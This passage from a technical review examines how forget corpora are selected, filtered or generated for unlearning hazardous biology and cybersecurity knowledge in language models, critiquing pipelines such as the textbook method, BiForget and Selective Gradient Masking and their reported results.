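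Zhu and colleagues conclude that their machine-written corpora beat filtering by a large margin. Their corpora did beat these two filtered ones in most comparisons, but the baseline was weak. A rater that correctly answers "is this computer science?" still produces a bad forget corpus. GPT-4o-mini would have selected very different text if it had received detailed instructions about what counts as an attack, as Mixtral did. The results therefore give little reason to prefer generation over filtering with a well-specified target.

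### Training a model without the removed text

Judging a selection by reading documents and counting mistakes is slow, and people disagree about what is hazardous. Another way is to train one model with the selected text and another without it, then compare their knowledge. This is expensive, but *Deep Ignorance* did it with models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Differences between the models should therefore come mainly from the filtering.

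The researchers first had to repair WMDP's biology test, because they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. They removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left a "robust" subset of 868. They also made a completion version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the list of choices. Instead, the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, after adjusting for length.

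| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Robust multiple choice | Completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

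With the blocklist alone, the multiple-choice score fell from 42.97% to 35.37% and the completion score from 36.34% to 24.44%, which is no better than guessing. The removed text included a lot about basketball, but it also contained most of what the model would otherwise have learned about these questions.

The classifier made little difference to these scores, although it returned almost half of the flagged final-stage documents to the training data. With around a thousand questions, sampling error alone is about one and a half percentage points per score, so the four filtered models are hard to tell apart. The documents that the classifier returned evidently taught the model little that the test could detect. This is better evidence that they are harmless than a label would be, because it is based on their effect on a model. The models whose training data was filtered with the classifier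 also had slightly higher general ability.

A comparison with the 0.5 threshold would have been even more useful for building a forget corpus, since it would have shown whether the 1.8 million highest-scoring documents account for most of the effect. *Deep Ignorance* released a model trained with that threshold but left it out of the published comparison.

The researchers ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, and both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the official forget papers, far more than models that had safeguards added afterwards. This suggests that the knowledge was absent and not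 just suppressed.

The experiment can't show how well the filter removes hazardous biology outside the benchmark, because the blocklist, the classifier's main labels and the test questions all derive from the same collection of papers.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI filter pretraining data

AI companies filter pretraining data for weapons knowledge too, but have published less about it. In August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* criticized developers who mentioned such filtering for not saying precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Anthropic published a fuller description the same month.

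In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest searched for names from a list. Another used two language models, one specialized on harmful documents, and flagged any text that model predicted much better than the other did. The two most successful were a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples.

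The researchers had no labeled documents for testing these methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless texts, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. On this test the large model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1, and the small model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over all the pretraining data, so they used the small one throughout and tried adding the large one as a second step.

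Chen and colleagues found that adding the better classifier made their filter worse. When they trained models on the filtered data, the two-step filter slightly raised the weapons score instead of lowering it. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that a short written description may not capture what counts as harmful. A test made of exam answers can't measure how a classifier will treat oil-price stories or forum posts. A developer who picks a rater for a forget corpus by testing it on machine-written examples runs the same risk.

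Chen and colleagues settled on the small classifier alone. Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because it removes a third of the model's margin over random guessing. They also read a sample of flagged documents and found that these matched the harmful content they targeted. This check can reveal false alarms but not harmful documents that the filter missed, which may account for the remaining two thirds of the margin.

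OpenAI's descriptions are much shorter. According to *gpt oss*, the documentation for the open models OpenAI released in August 2025, the company reused GPT-4o's weapons filters to filter the models' pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Halving a dataset requires no judgment about individual documents, so it avoids a classifier's errors, but it removes harmless and hazardous biology in equal proportion. It would also leave in facts that appear in many papers.

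### Training methods that tolerate missing labels

If every practical classifier misses something, a developer can look for a training method that suffers less from the misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose one, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They argue for it partly on the grounds that filters are imprecise, and cite a precision of 44% for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, but that figure is the blocklist's precision.

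SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted knowledge before training begins. Training on text labeled "forget" changes only the reserved part. During training on text labeled "retain", the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabeled text can change any part of the network. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which should remove the unwanted knowledge.

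The method tolerates missed documents because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and hiding the labels of some of the Spanish stories. With 20% hidden, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but after removal it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

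They also varied both kinds of labeling error together. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering in nearly all cases, except when the classifier caught every Spanish story, but it usually left the model somewhat worse at English.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of a real classifier's errors. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own automatic system. Articles on medicine or chemistry often contain biology that such labels miss. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. In the neighboring subjects, it did as much damage as losing 38% of the training computation, compared with 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the strict one.

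Shilov and colleagues measured how well these models predict text, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. They did not try to remove weapons knowledge. The method also has to be used from the start of training, so it can't help a developer who needs a forget corpus for an existing model.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. When they removed the labels from half of all the data, their method isolated the unwanted knowledge much better than filtering did. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the larger runs had accurate labels throughout. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used the method in its production models when the results came out in July 2026.

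In both the Spanish test and the half-labeled one, the researchers chose which labels to hide, so the unlabeled text resembled the labeled text. But a real classifier tends to miss whole kinds of document, such as posts in slang or lectures in plain language. Absorption may fail for those documents because the reserved part has never trained on anything like them. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind among the questions they leave open.

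## How does a language model write a forget corpus from the name of a domain?

A language model writes new documents instead of selecting existing ones, as keyword search and classifiers do, so the developer needs neither a database to search nor labeled examples. In the pipeline that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, the developer supplies only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity", and a language model produces a textbook corpus, which is a forget corpus made of textbook-style passages.

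The textbook form comes from earlier work that trained models on machine-written lessons. GPT-4o-mini wrote the chapters at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how randomly the model picks each word, and at 0.7 the same prompt gives a different chapter each time.

### From one name to 20,000 passages

Every request begins by casting the model as a scholar with more than twenty years of experience in the domain. The pipeline then runs as follows:

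1. The generator names ten subdomains of the domain.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. That makes 10 × 4 × 20 = 800 bullet points.
3. For each bullet point, it writes five chapters, or 4,000 in all.
4. The developer splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The corpus therefore contains five passages per chapter on average. They look more like paragraphs than "sentences", because each sample that Zhu and colleagues print opens with several sentences.

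### What each choice favors

The name of the domain strongly influences what the model writes because the developer supplies nothing else. "Biosecurity" and "cybersecurity" refer to protection against attacks, so a good cybersecurity textbook can spend most of its pages on passwords, backups and incident response. None of the prompts mentions weapons, attacks or misuse. By contrast, the instructions given to Mixtral for the official cybersecurity corpus defined in detail what counted as offensive material.

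The generator chooses the ten subdomains. Nobody compares them with a threat model, so if the generator leaves out a subdomain that matters to attackers, no later step can restore it. The developer can read ten names in a minute, so a gap is easiest to catch at this stage.

The bullet-point prompt asks for "essential concepts and practical applications", and both it and the chapter prompt ask for an engaging, accessible and age-appropriate book. These instructions favor explanations of ideas over procedures that a reader could follow. For example, a children's textbook on sourdough would explain that yeast makes bubbles, and a PhD textbook might discuss how bacteria and yeast share a food supply, but neither has to cover what to do when the dough won't rise.

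Half of the 4,000 chapters are for schoolchildren. Most of what an elementary school pupil can learn about biology or computers counts as basic knowledge in the WMDP benchmark's three-level scheme, and the target model should keep it. These chapters could still be useful if they help the unlearning method recognize a topic in plain language as well as in technical prose, but they could also cause the method to damage basic knowledge.

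Writing five chapters per bullet point adds new wording but few new topics. The corpus has at most 800 topics, and probably fewer, because the four lists for each subdomain are likely to overlap.

Keeping the longest passages favors explanation and argument over terse facts. The most usable content in technical writing is often short, such as a temperature, a quantity, a command or one step in a numbered list, so the length rule would tend to drop it. The rule probably also favors the undergraduate and PhD chapters, where sentences are longer, and so offsets some of the bias towards schoolbook text. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many passages from each audience level survive, but some of their printed samples are clearly written for children.

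### The Keyword corpora

Zhu and colleagues compared their textbooks with a simpler kind of generated text. Their Keyword-Bio and Keyword-Cyber corpora each contain 20,000 short examples, also written by GPT-4o-mini. In the main text, they describe the method as naively asking for key facts about a keyword, but the prompts in the appendix include an intermediate step. The model first lists five subdomains, then writes a single key fact about one of them. If the requests were spread evenly, each subdomain would have 4,000 facts.

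The published prompt specifies a "non-repetitive" fact but has no place for the model's earlier answers, which the model would need in order to avoid repeating them. A model given the same request 4,000 times will tend to return the same few famous facts.

The Keyword prompts also specify precise statements based on verified information, with no introductory phrases. So the two kinds of corpus differ in form as well as in the number of steps. A Keyword example is a single isolated fact, while a textbook passage embeds its facts in an explanation. If textbooks work better, the cause could be their variety, length or style, and comparing the two corpora can't separate these.

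### Measuring diversity with Self-BLEU

Zhu and colleagues designed the extra steps to make the text more diverse. They expected diversity to help because earlier research had found that models learn more from varied synthetic text during fine-tuning. The same might not hold when a model has to lose knowledge, so they tested it.

Their measure of diversity was Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, introduced to catch text generators that kept producing nearly the same sentence. (This was a different team from the one behind the textbook pipeline.) It builds on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others in its own collection and takes the average. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it as

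$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\text{BLEU}\big(s,\; S \setminus \{s\}\big)$$

where S is the collection and S \ {s} is every text in it except s. A higher score means more repetition and less diversity. The cost grows with the square of the collection's size, so a full calculation on 20,000 passages involves about 400 million pairs.

The score depends heavily on the length of the word sequences. In *Texygen*, the output of one model scored 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with sequences of up to five. Zhu and colleagues don't state which length they used for the textbooks, so their scores are useful for comparing versions of the pipeline with each other but not with other work.

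Self-BLEU also measures wording, not content. "Feed the starter twice a day" and "give the culture fresh flour every morning and evening" share almost no words, so a collection of such paraphrases would look diverse while repeating a single instruction. "Bake the loaf at 250 degrees" and "bake the loaf at 150 degrees" would look almost identical, although only the first temperature works for bread.

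### Removing the steps

To find out what each step contributes, Zhu and colleagues removed the bullet points, then also the audience levels, and then also the subdomains. Each resulting corpus had 5,000 chapters instead of 4,000. They used each corpus to make Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearn hazardous knowledge with three methods (RMU, RR and ELM), and averaged the six results. "Utility" is their combined score, which rises when a model loses accuracy on WMDP and falls when it loses general ability.

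| Steps kept | Chapter prompts × chapters each | Self-BLEU, biology | Utility, biology | Self-BLEU, cybersecurity | Utility, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 × 5 | 0.758 | 17.83 | 0.811 | 17.33 |
| Subdomains and audiences | 40 × 125 | 0.880 | 13.50 | 0.880 | 17.38 |
| Subdomains | 10 × 500 | 0.899 | 12.71 | 0.903 | 17.80 |
| None | 1 × 5,000 | 0.930 | 14.17 | 0.930 | 16.93 |

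Removing any of the steps raises Self-BLEU, so each step makes the wording more varied. The bullet points account for about 70% of the change in biology and nearly 60% in cybersecurity. Their large share makes sense, because removing them cuts the number of different chapter prompts from 800 to 40.

Utility doesn't follow the same pattern. In cybersecurity it varies by less than one point. In biology it drops when the bullet points are removed, but the most repetitive corpus, with 5,000 chapters from a single prompt, yields higher utility than the two intermediate versions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that greater diversity "may enhance unlearning".

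### Does diversity help?

Results vary widely between settings, which is not visible in the averages. Zhu and colleagues give the results for each setting in their appendix and, for the Harry Potter novels, in their main comparison. The table below compares the full pipeline with the version that has no intermediate steps.

| Model and method | Biology, all steps | Biology, no steps | Cybersecurity, all steps | Cybersecurity, no steps | Harry Potter, all steps | Harry Potter, no steps |
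|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 22.4 | 26.8 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Mistral, RR | 21.5 | 16.1 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 32.6 | 27.9 |
| Mistral, ELM | 13.5 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 22.9 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3, RMU | 15.5 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3, RR | 21.4 | 5.0 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 33.4 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3, ELM | 12.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 10.2 |

In biology, the full pipeline leads the version with no steps by an average of 3.7 points across six settings, but the standard error is about 3.2, so this doesn't establish a general benefit. Three quarters of the total gap comes from one setting, RR on Llama-3. Without it, the means are 17.1 for the full pipeline and 16.0 for the version with no steps. The full pipeline does better in four of the six settings, but with RMU the version with no steps does better on both models, by more than four points each time.

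The result for RR on Llama-3 is still unexplained. With the full pipeline, the model's biology score fell from 71.0% to 37.7%. With each of the three reduced corpora, it stayed between 63% and 65%, so the model forgot very little. The three corpora were generated separately, so one bad corpus probably isn't the cause. The bullet points seem to supply something that matters to RR on this model in biology. It didn't matter in cybersecurity, where RR made the same model forget nearly as much without any of the steps.

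The cybersecurity results support the claim even less. The version with no steps does better in three settings and nearly ties in a fourth. Its mean is slightly lower only because of ELM on Mistral, and without that setting it would be ahead by about one point.

The methods also use very different amounts of the corpus. Under the training settings that Zhu and colleagues list, RMU draws at most about 400 forget passages, RR about 1,600 and ELM about 6,400. A run of RMU therefore trains on no more than 2% of the textbook corpus and can include text from at most half of its 800 bullet points. This may be why a broader corpus helps RMU little. Alternatively, RMU may work more reliably when the passages resemble each other, because it pushes all forget text in one random direction. The ablation can't distinguish these explanations, partly because removing a step changes the text's topics and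 reading level as well as its diversity. For example, removing the audience levels also removes the children's chapters.

The evidence for the full pipeline is strongest on Harry Potter, where the pipeline leads in all six settings, though by less than a tenth of a point with RMU on Mistral, and has a mean of 28.05 against 21.67. A novel series contains thousands of particular people, places and events, and a model that just writes chapter after chapter about "Harry Potter" may keep returning to the same few. In two of the six settings, however, the published row for the full pipeline has the same test scores as the row for excerpts from the novels but a different utility, so at least one of the two rows must contain an error. The full pipeline also leads in the four settings without this problem.

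The extra steps also appear to protect neighboring knowledge without weakening forgetting, a benefit that utility almost entirely leaves out, but the evidence is doubtful. After RMU on Mistral, the full cybersecurity textbook left the model's score on an introductory computer security exam at 64.7%, close to the original 66.0%, while the three reduced versions cut it to around 30%. But in their main comparison of corpora, Zhu and colleagues report scores of 64% to 65% for all five cybersecurity corpora in that setting, including the scraped one that nearly wiped out arithmetic. Scores this uniform look more like a reporting mistake than evidence that all five corpora spare neighboring knowledge equally.

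### Later pipelines that start from a name

In 2026, Xu and colleagues adapted the first step of the textbook pipeline in a system called BiForget. A model lists "seeds" for a domain, such as its concepts or characters, then writes two or three sentences about each one at several temperatures. This stage stops when new text changes the average distance in meaning between passages by only a small amount, rather than at a fixed target like 4,000 chapters. A second stage uses prompts meant to draw out knowledge that ordinary questions miss.

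They object that the original relies on an outside generator instead of the target model, misses implicit knowledge and variations in style, and measures diversity by overlapping words (Self-BLEU). They replace Self-BLEU with *remote-clique*, which turns each passage into a vector representing its meaning and measures how far apart the vectors are.

| Biology corpus | Remote-clique (higher is more diverse) |
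|---|---|
| Official | 0.1365 |
| Textbook | 0.1534 |
| Keyword | 0.1813 |
| Filter | 0.3366 |
| BiForget | 0.3631 |

By this measure, the textbook corpus is less diverse than the list of facts, and the order is the same in cybersecurity (0.1611 against 0.2024). Length may be part of the reason, since a passage that mixes several ideas tends to lie nearer the middle of the field than a single fact does. Still, the result weakens the case that the textbook corpus has an advantage over the Keyword corpora because it covers a wider range of content.

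Diversity in meaning doesn't predict forgetting well either. When Xu and colleagues used RMU on Llama-3, the official and textbook corpora lowered the biology score far more than the more diverse Keyword and Filter corpora did, although BiForget, the most diverse of all, lowered it most. A corpus can be diverse because it covers every part of a hazard or because it includes text on other subjects, and neither Self-BLEU nor remote-clique distinguishes the two. BiForget's stopping rule has a related weakness. It ends generation when new passages stop adding variety, but the generator can run out of new material for its prompts before it has covered the domain.

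Better evidence for working in steps comes from a different task, making a model forget a famous person. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a name and ask the target model about that person many times. They keep the people, works and events that recur in its answers, ask about each of those in turn, and link the results into a graph. The model then writes questions and answers from the links. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.678 on questions about the person. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.675 with questions from direct prompting and to 0.537 with the stepwise questions.

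The stepwise version also led to more forgetting with the three other training methods tested, so its advantage is more consistent than the one in the textbook ablation. But it can also damage related knowledge. With negative preference optimization, one of those three methods, the stepwise questions lowered the score on the person from 0.678 to 0.330 and the score on related people and facts from 0.690 to 0.404. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps, because the graph also gives more weight to whatever the model recalls most often.

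How much a corpus matters can also depend on the unlearning method. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, collected passages by text search to stop models from reciting particular songs and books, then gave the same passages to three unlearning methods. On average over three models, the number of passages that a model could recite fell by 10.5% with one method, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with a third, so a test of the first method alone would have made the text search look ineffective. The third method also caused an 83.5% drop in recitable passages from works that the models were not supposed to forget.

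The same caution applies to the textbook ablation, which averages over RMU, RR and ELM, because a developer would use only one of these methods. A developer who uses RR to remove biology from Llama-3 has a good reason to keep the bullet points. One who uses RMU could ask for 5,000 chapters on "biosecurity" with a single prompt and, on this evidence, expect at least as good a score.

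## Is the model that has to forget a better author?

GPT-4o-mini wrote the textbook corpora used to make Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B forget. These models learned from different data, so GPT-4o-mini's chapters may explain things that Mistral never learned and omit things that it knows. A forget corpus should match what the target model knows, so the obvious approach is to have the target model write it. Xu and colleagues designed BiForget around this idea.

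The argument holds only if a mismatch does harm and a model's own text avoids the mismatch. Researchers have tested the first claim under controlled conditions. The second has less support, and the most direct test of it produced opposite results for two models.

### What a mismatch does

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured the harm using facts that a model could only have learned from their training. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. For each of 20 authors, they split 15 facts into three groups of five and taught the model two of the groups. The forget corpus contained one of the taught groups and, in some runs, the group the model had never seen. They ran 60 steps of gradient ascent and tracked the probability the model gave the correct answers.

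| Facts | Before | After, corpus of known facts | After, corpus of known and never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, in the corpus | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known, left out of the corpus | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After unlearning five facts about a person with the corpus of known facts, the model forgot the five omitted facts hardly more than it forgot facts about unrelated authors. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, the model will retain most of what it knows about a topic that the corpus misses.

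Adding the never-learned facts barely changed how much of its target the model forgot, but it did far more damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. Kim and colleagues traced this to the gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. Gradient ascent has something specific to weaken only if the model has learned the fact. The gradient for a never-learned fact also overlapped much more with the gradient for the facts to be kept.

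These runs used gradient ascent with no retain loss, about the harshest setting available. RMU pushes activations towards a random direction whether or not the model knows the passage, so text the model never learned may do less harm with RMU, or a different kind of harm.

### Own text against collected text

Models were writing their own forget corpora before BiForget. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) had models describe famous people and then unlearn the descriptions. For comparison, they ran gradient ascent on passages from each person's Wikipedia page. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces, averaged over 100 people.

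| Model and text | Questions about the person | Questions about related people and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, own text | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini, before | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, own text | 21.6 | 50.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini, Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 |

Llama-3 forgot equally well from Wikipedia pages and from text it wrote itself, but it kept more neighboring knowledge with its own text. Phi-3 forgot much more from its own text but lost slightly more neighboring knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages contain a lot of irrelevant material, while a model's own description is closer to its memory.

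Another of their measurements, Llama-3's loss on passages about the person, is less favorable to the model's own text. This loss should rise if the unlearning worked. It rose from 227 to 259 after unlearning on the model's own text and to 1,641 after unlearning on Wikipedia's. Part of the larger rise is general damage, since the loss on unrelated passages also rose from 230 to 766. Even so, after unlearning its own descriptions, Llama-3 could predict other people's writing about the same person almost as well as before.

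In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) used text written by the model itself to try to remove abilities instead of facts. They wanted Llama-3 to stop producing toxic text, recognizing people's names in a passage, and writing code. For toxicity and code, they searched automatically for instructions that made the model reveal as much as possible. They gave each instruction a combined score for the relevance and diversity of the text it produced, and trained a small neural network to predict which instructions to try next. For names, they asked the model to list them. They then trained an add-on to the model's weights on the resulting text and subtracted it. In further rounds, they alternated between adding an add-on trained on retain text and subtracting another trained on forget text.

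The comparison between sources of text used settings that led to about the same amount of forgetting, and measured the damage to the model's other abilities. For toxicity, the measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It rose from 7.2 to 10.4 with collected toxic text, but only to 7.8 with text that the model wrote from the same opening lines. For names, the average score on other categories, such as places and dates, fell from 0.46 in the original model to 0.28 with the model's own text and 0.23 with collected text, both poor results.

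In the coding experiment, however, collected programs worked better than the model's own on both measures. After a single subtraction, the model that had unlearned its own programs still solved 5.3% of the coding problems and 59.6% of the arithmetic problems it was meant to keep solving. With collected programs, the figures were 1.9% and 65.2%. Xie and colleagues' full method closes the gap through extra rounds, but those are part of the training procedure, not a result of who wrote the text.

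Toxicity is also an unusually good case for self-written text, because the model's toxic output is itself what the developer wants to remove. With hazardous knowledge, the developer cares about everything a determined user could extract from the model, which may be much more than the model writes when asked for an overview.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) extends this idea. The developer specifies only the tasks to keep, and the model unlearns text that it generates itself, on the intuition that these outputs represent its knowledge. The developer therefore doesn't need to anticipate every hazard, but the method depends even more heavily on that intuition.

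None of these comparisons isolates the effect of authorship, because Wikipedia pages and collected programs also differ from a model's own text in length, focus and style. To isolate it, researchers have to compare the target model's text with text that another model writes from the same prompts.

### How BiForget works

By default, BiForget prompts the target model for six seed topics per round. But the published pseudocode draws the seeds only once, before the first round. If the program works that way, most of the corpus comes from six topics. For each seed, the model answers questions and writes short summaries at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2. A domain check discards off-topic passages.

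The stopping rule uses the average distance in meaning between passages. If **h**ᵢ is the vector that represents the meaning of passage i, the average over n passages is

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)\big)$$

The program recomputes this value after every batch and stops when it has changed by less than 0.001.

Because the value is an average over all pairs, the rule gets easier to satisfy as the corpus grows. Suppose each batch contains 100 passages. With 900 earlier passages, 19% of all pairs include a new passage, so generation continues if the average for those pairs differs from the old average by more than about 0.005. With 9,900 earlier passages, only 2% of pairs include a new one, and the difference has to exceed 0.05. A large corpus can therefore meet the rule while the model is still producing new material.

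The second stage adds up to 1,000 passages from adversarial prompts. The model also writes 1,000 question-and-answer pairs about the domain, which BiForget filters with Min-k%, a likelihood test from research on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The test scores the least probable fifth of the tokens, on the theory that a memorized text contains few tokens to which the model gives a low probability. BiForget keeps a pair if these tokens score above 0.3.

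This test may not identify memorized text. The model has just written these pairs, so it will tend to assign them high probability whether it memorized them or confidently made them up. The test will probably also favor common knowledge over rare facts. Kim and colleagues avoid such tests because earlier research found that they perform near chance on pretraining data. They instead ask the model the same question several times and drop the answer if the replies contradict each other, though they acknowledge that a consistent mistake would pass.

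Xu and colleagues have some evidence that the likelihood test helps. On Harry Potter, removing the test made the books easier to detect in the unlearned model, moving a leakage score from −15.1 to −21.7, where zero is ideal. But removing the test also removed the passages it had let through, so the benefit may come from having more text. The experiment used gradient ascent, which left the model with no measurable ability on the material it was supposed to keep.

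BiForget relies partly on a stronger model, because GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates. The target model wrote all the passages, and took about five hours on one high-end graphics processor to write the Harry Potter corpus.

### The theoretical argument

Xu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the target model is the better author. Let p_f be the distribution of the true forget text, the training passages that taught the model the unwanted knowledge. The ideal training step would follow g_f, the average gradient over those passages. The developer doesn't have them and instead uses generated text with distribution q, whose average gradient is g(q). The argument concerns how far g(q) can be from g_f.

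They assume that similar passages have similar gradients. If two passages are a distance d apart, their gradients differ by at most L·d, for some constant L. Now pair each generated passage with a true one. The difference between the two average gradients can't exceed L times the average distance between partners. This holds for every way of pairing them, including the one that makes the average distance smallest. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance W₁, so

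$$\lVert g(q)-g_f\rVert \;\le\; L\,W_1(q,\,p_f)$$

This part is sound if the assumption holds, but the assumption is strong for text. Two recipes that differ only in oven temperature may have very different gradients, so L may have to be very large, which would make the bound loose.

The conclusion depends on a further step, that the target model's text lies closer to the true forget text than another model's does:

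$$W_1(q_{\text{target}},\,p_f)\;\le\;W_1(q_{\text{other}},\,p_f)$$

Xu and colleagues assume without proof that the target model is the better author, because it learned from the true forget text while the other model learned from different data. But a large commercial model was probably trained on much of the same public text and may reproduce it more accurately than a small model can. Chat training also makes the target model's output less like the documents it first learned from.

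Even if we grant this step, the conclusion doesn't follow. Xu and colleagues infer that the target model's text gives the smaller gradient error, but the inequality only sets an upper limit on each error. If the limits are 5 for the target model and 8 for the other, the actual errors could still be 4 and 2.

The test of this assumption covered one domain, Harry Potter, and compared corpora written by three models. It measured the distance in embedding space from the center of each corpus to the center of the domain's keyword. The target model's corpus was closest, at 14.94, followed by Llama-3-8B's at 18.01 and Qwen2.5-14B's at 19.74. The target model's lead of 3.07 over Llama-3-8B is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of its own score between runs, which was 2.76.

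The measure also doesn't fit the theory, which concerns distance from the true forget text, not from a keyword. The novels are 36.44 from the keyword, about twice as far as any of the three machine-written corpora. A corpus can evidently get closer to the phrase "Harry Potter" by becoming less like the books. The target model was also a favorable choice, because it comes from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark whose makers had trained it on the novels.

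### Own textbooks against another model's

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory by having GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B each write textbook corpora with the full pipeline, then using RR to make Mistral and Llama-3 unlearn each corpus.

| Target model | Author | Biology score after unlearning | Change in general ability | Utility, biology | Utility, Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
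| Mistral (67.5% before) | GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | −9.9% | 21.52 | 32.62 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 27.2% | −1.7% | 28.95 | 32.36 |
| Mistral | Llama-3 | 49.4% | −1.4% | 12.68 | 32.33 |
| Llama-3 (71.0% before) | GPT-4o-mini | 37.7% | −4.1% | 21.39 | 33.41 |
| Llama-3 | Mistral | 44.7% | −0.9% | 18.07 | 34.06 |
| Llama-3 | Llama-3 | 53.1% | +0.1% | 12.68 | 33.95 |

In biology, Mistral did best with its own textbooks, as the theory predicts, but Llama-3's textbooks were the least effective for both models, including Llama-3 itself. Both models had a utility of 12.68 with them, and the underlying scores show that this match is a coincidence.

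Averaging over the two target models helps to separate the effect of self-authorship from the quality of the author. Mean utility is 20.8 with text written by the target itself and 15.4 with text by the other open model, so self-authorship may add about five points. Mistral's text beats Llama-3's by an average of about 11 points (about 16 when Mistral is forgetting and about 5 when Llama-3 is), so the choice of author seems to matter about twice as much as whether the author is also the target. Always using GPT-4o-mini would have given a mean of 21.5, slightly better than always using the target. Four runs with one method are too few to show that the five-point benefit is real.

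The damage to general ability fits the argument for matching somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini's biology text did the most damage to both Llama-3 and Mistral, perhaps because it covers more that they never learned. The corpora that did less damage to Llama-3 also made it forget less, so that comparison isn't even. Mistral, however, forgot more with its own text than with GPT-4o-mini's and lost less general ability. Mistral's text also did little damage to Llama-3, which suggests that a model of similar size may be as good a match as the target.

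The choice of author made almost no difference on Harry Potter, the domain in which Xu and colleagues found the target model's text to be closest. All six unlearned models scored between 24% and 27% on a four-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%, so the test could show little difference between authors.

Llama-3 scored higher than Mistral on biology before unlearning, so ignorance doesn't explain its weak biology textbooks. It may have refused some of the textbook prompts, but probably not many, because they were for ordinary chapters on biosecurity. Llama-3 can write an effective corpus for itself, since unlearning on its own text with BiForget's prompts and RMU lowered its biology score to 26.5%. The prompts, the unlearning method or both therefore seem to matter a great deal.

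### What the target model leaves out

Xu and colleagues concede that a model writes poorly about a field it knows poorly, and they blame this for BiForget's weaker results in cybersecurity. Before unlearning, Llama-3 scored 47.2% in cybersecurity, compared with 71.1% in biology.

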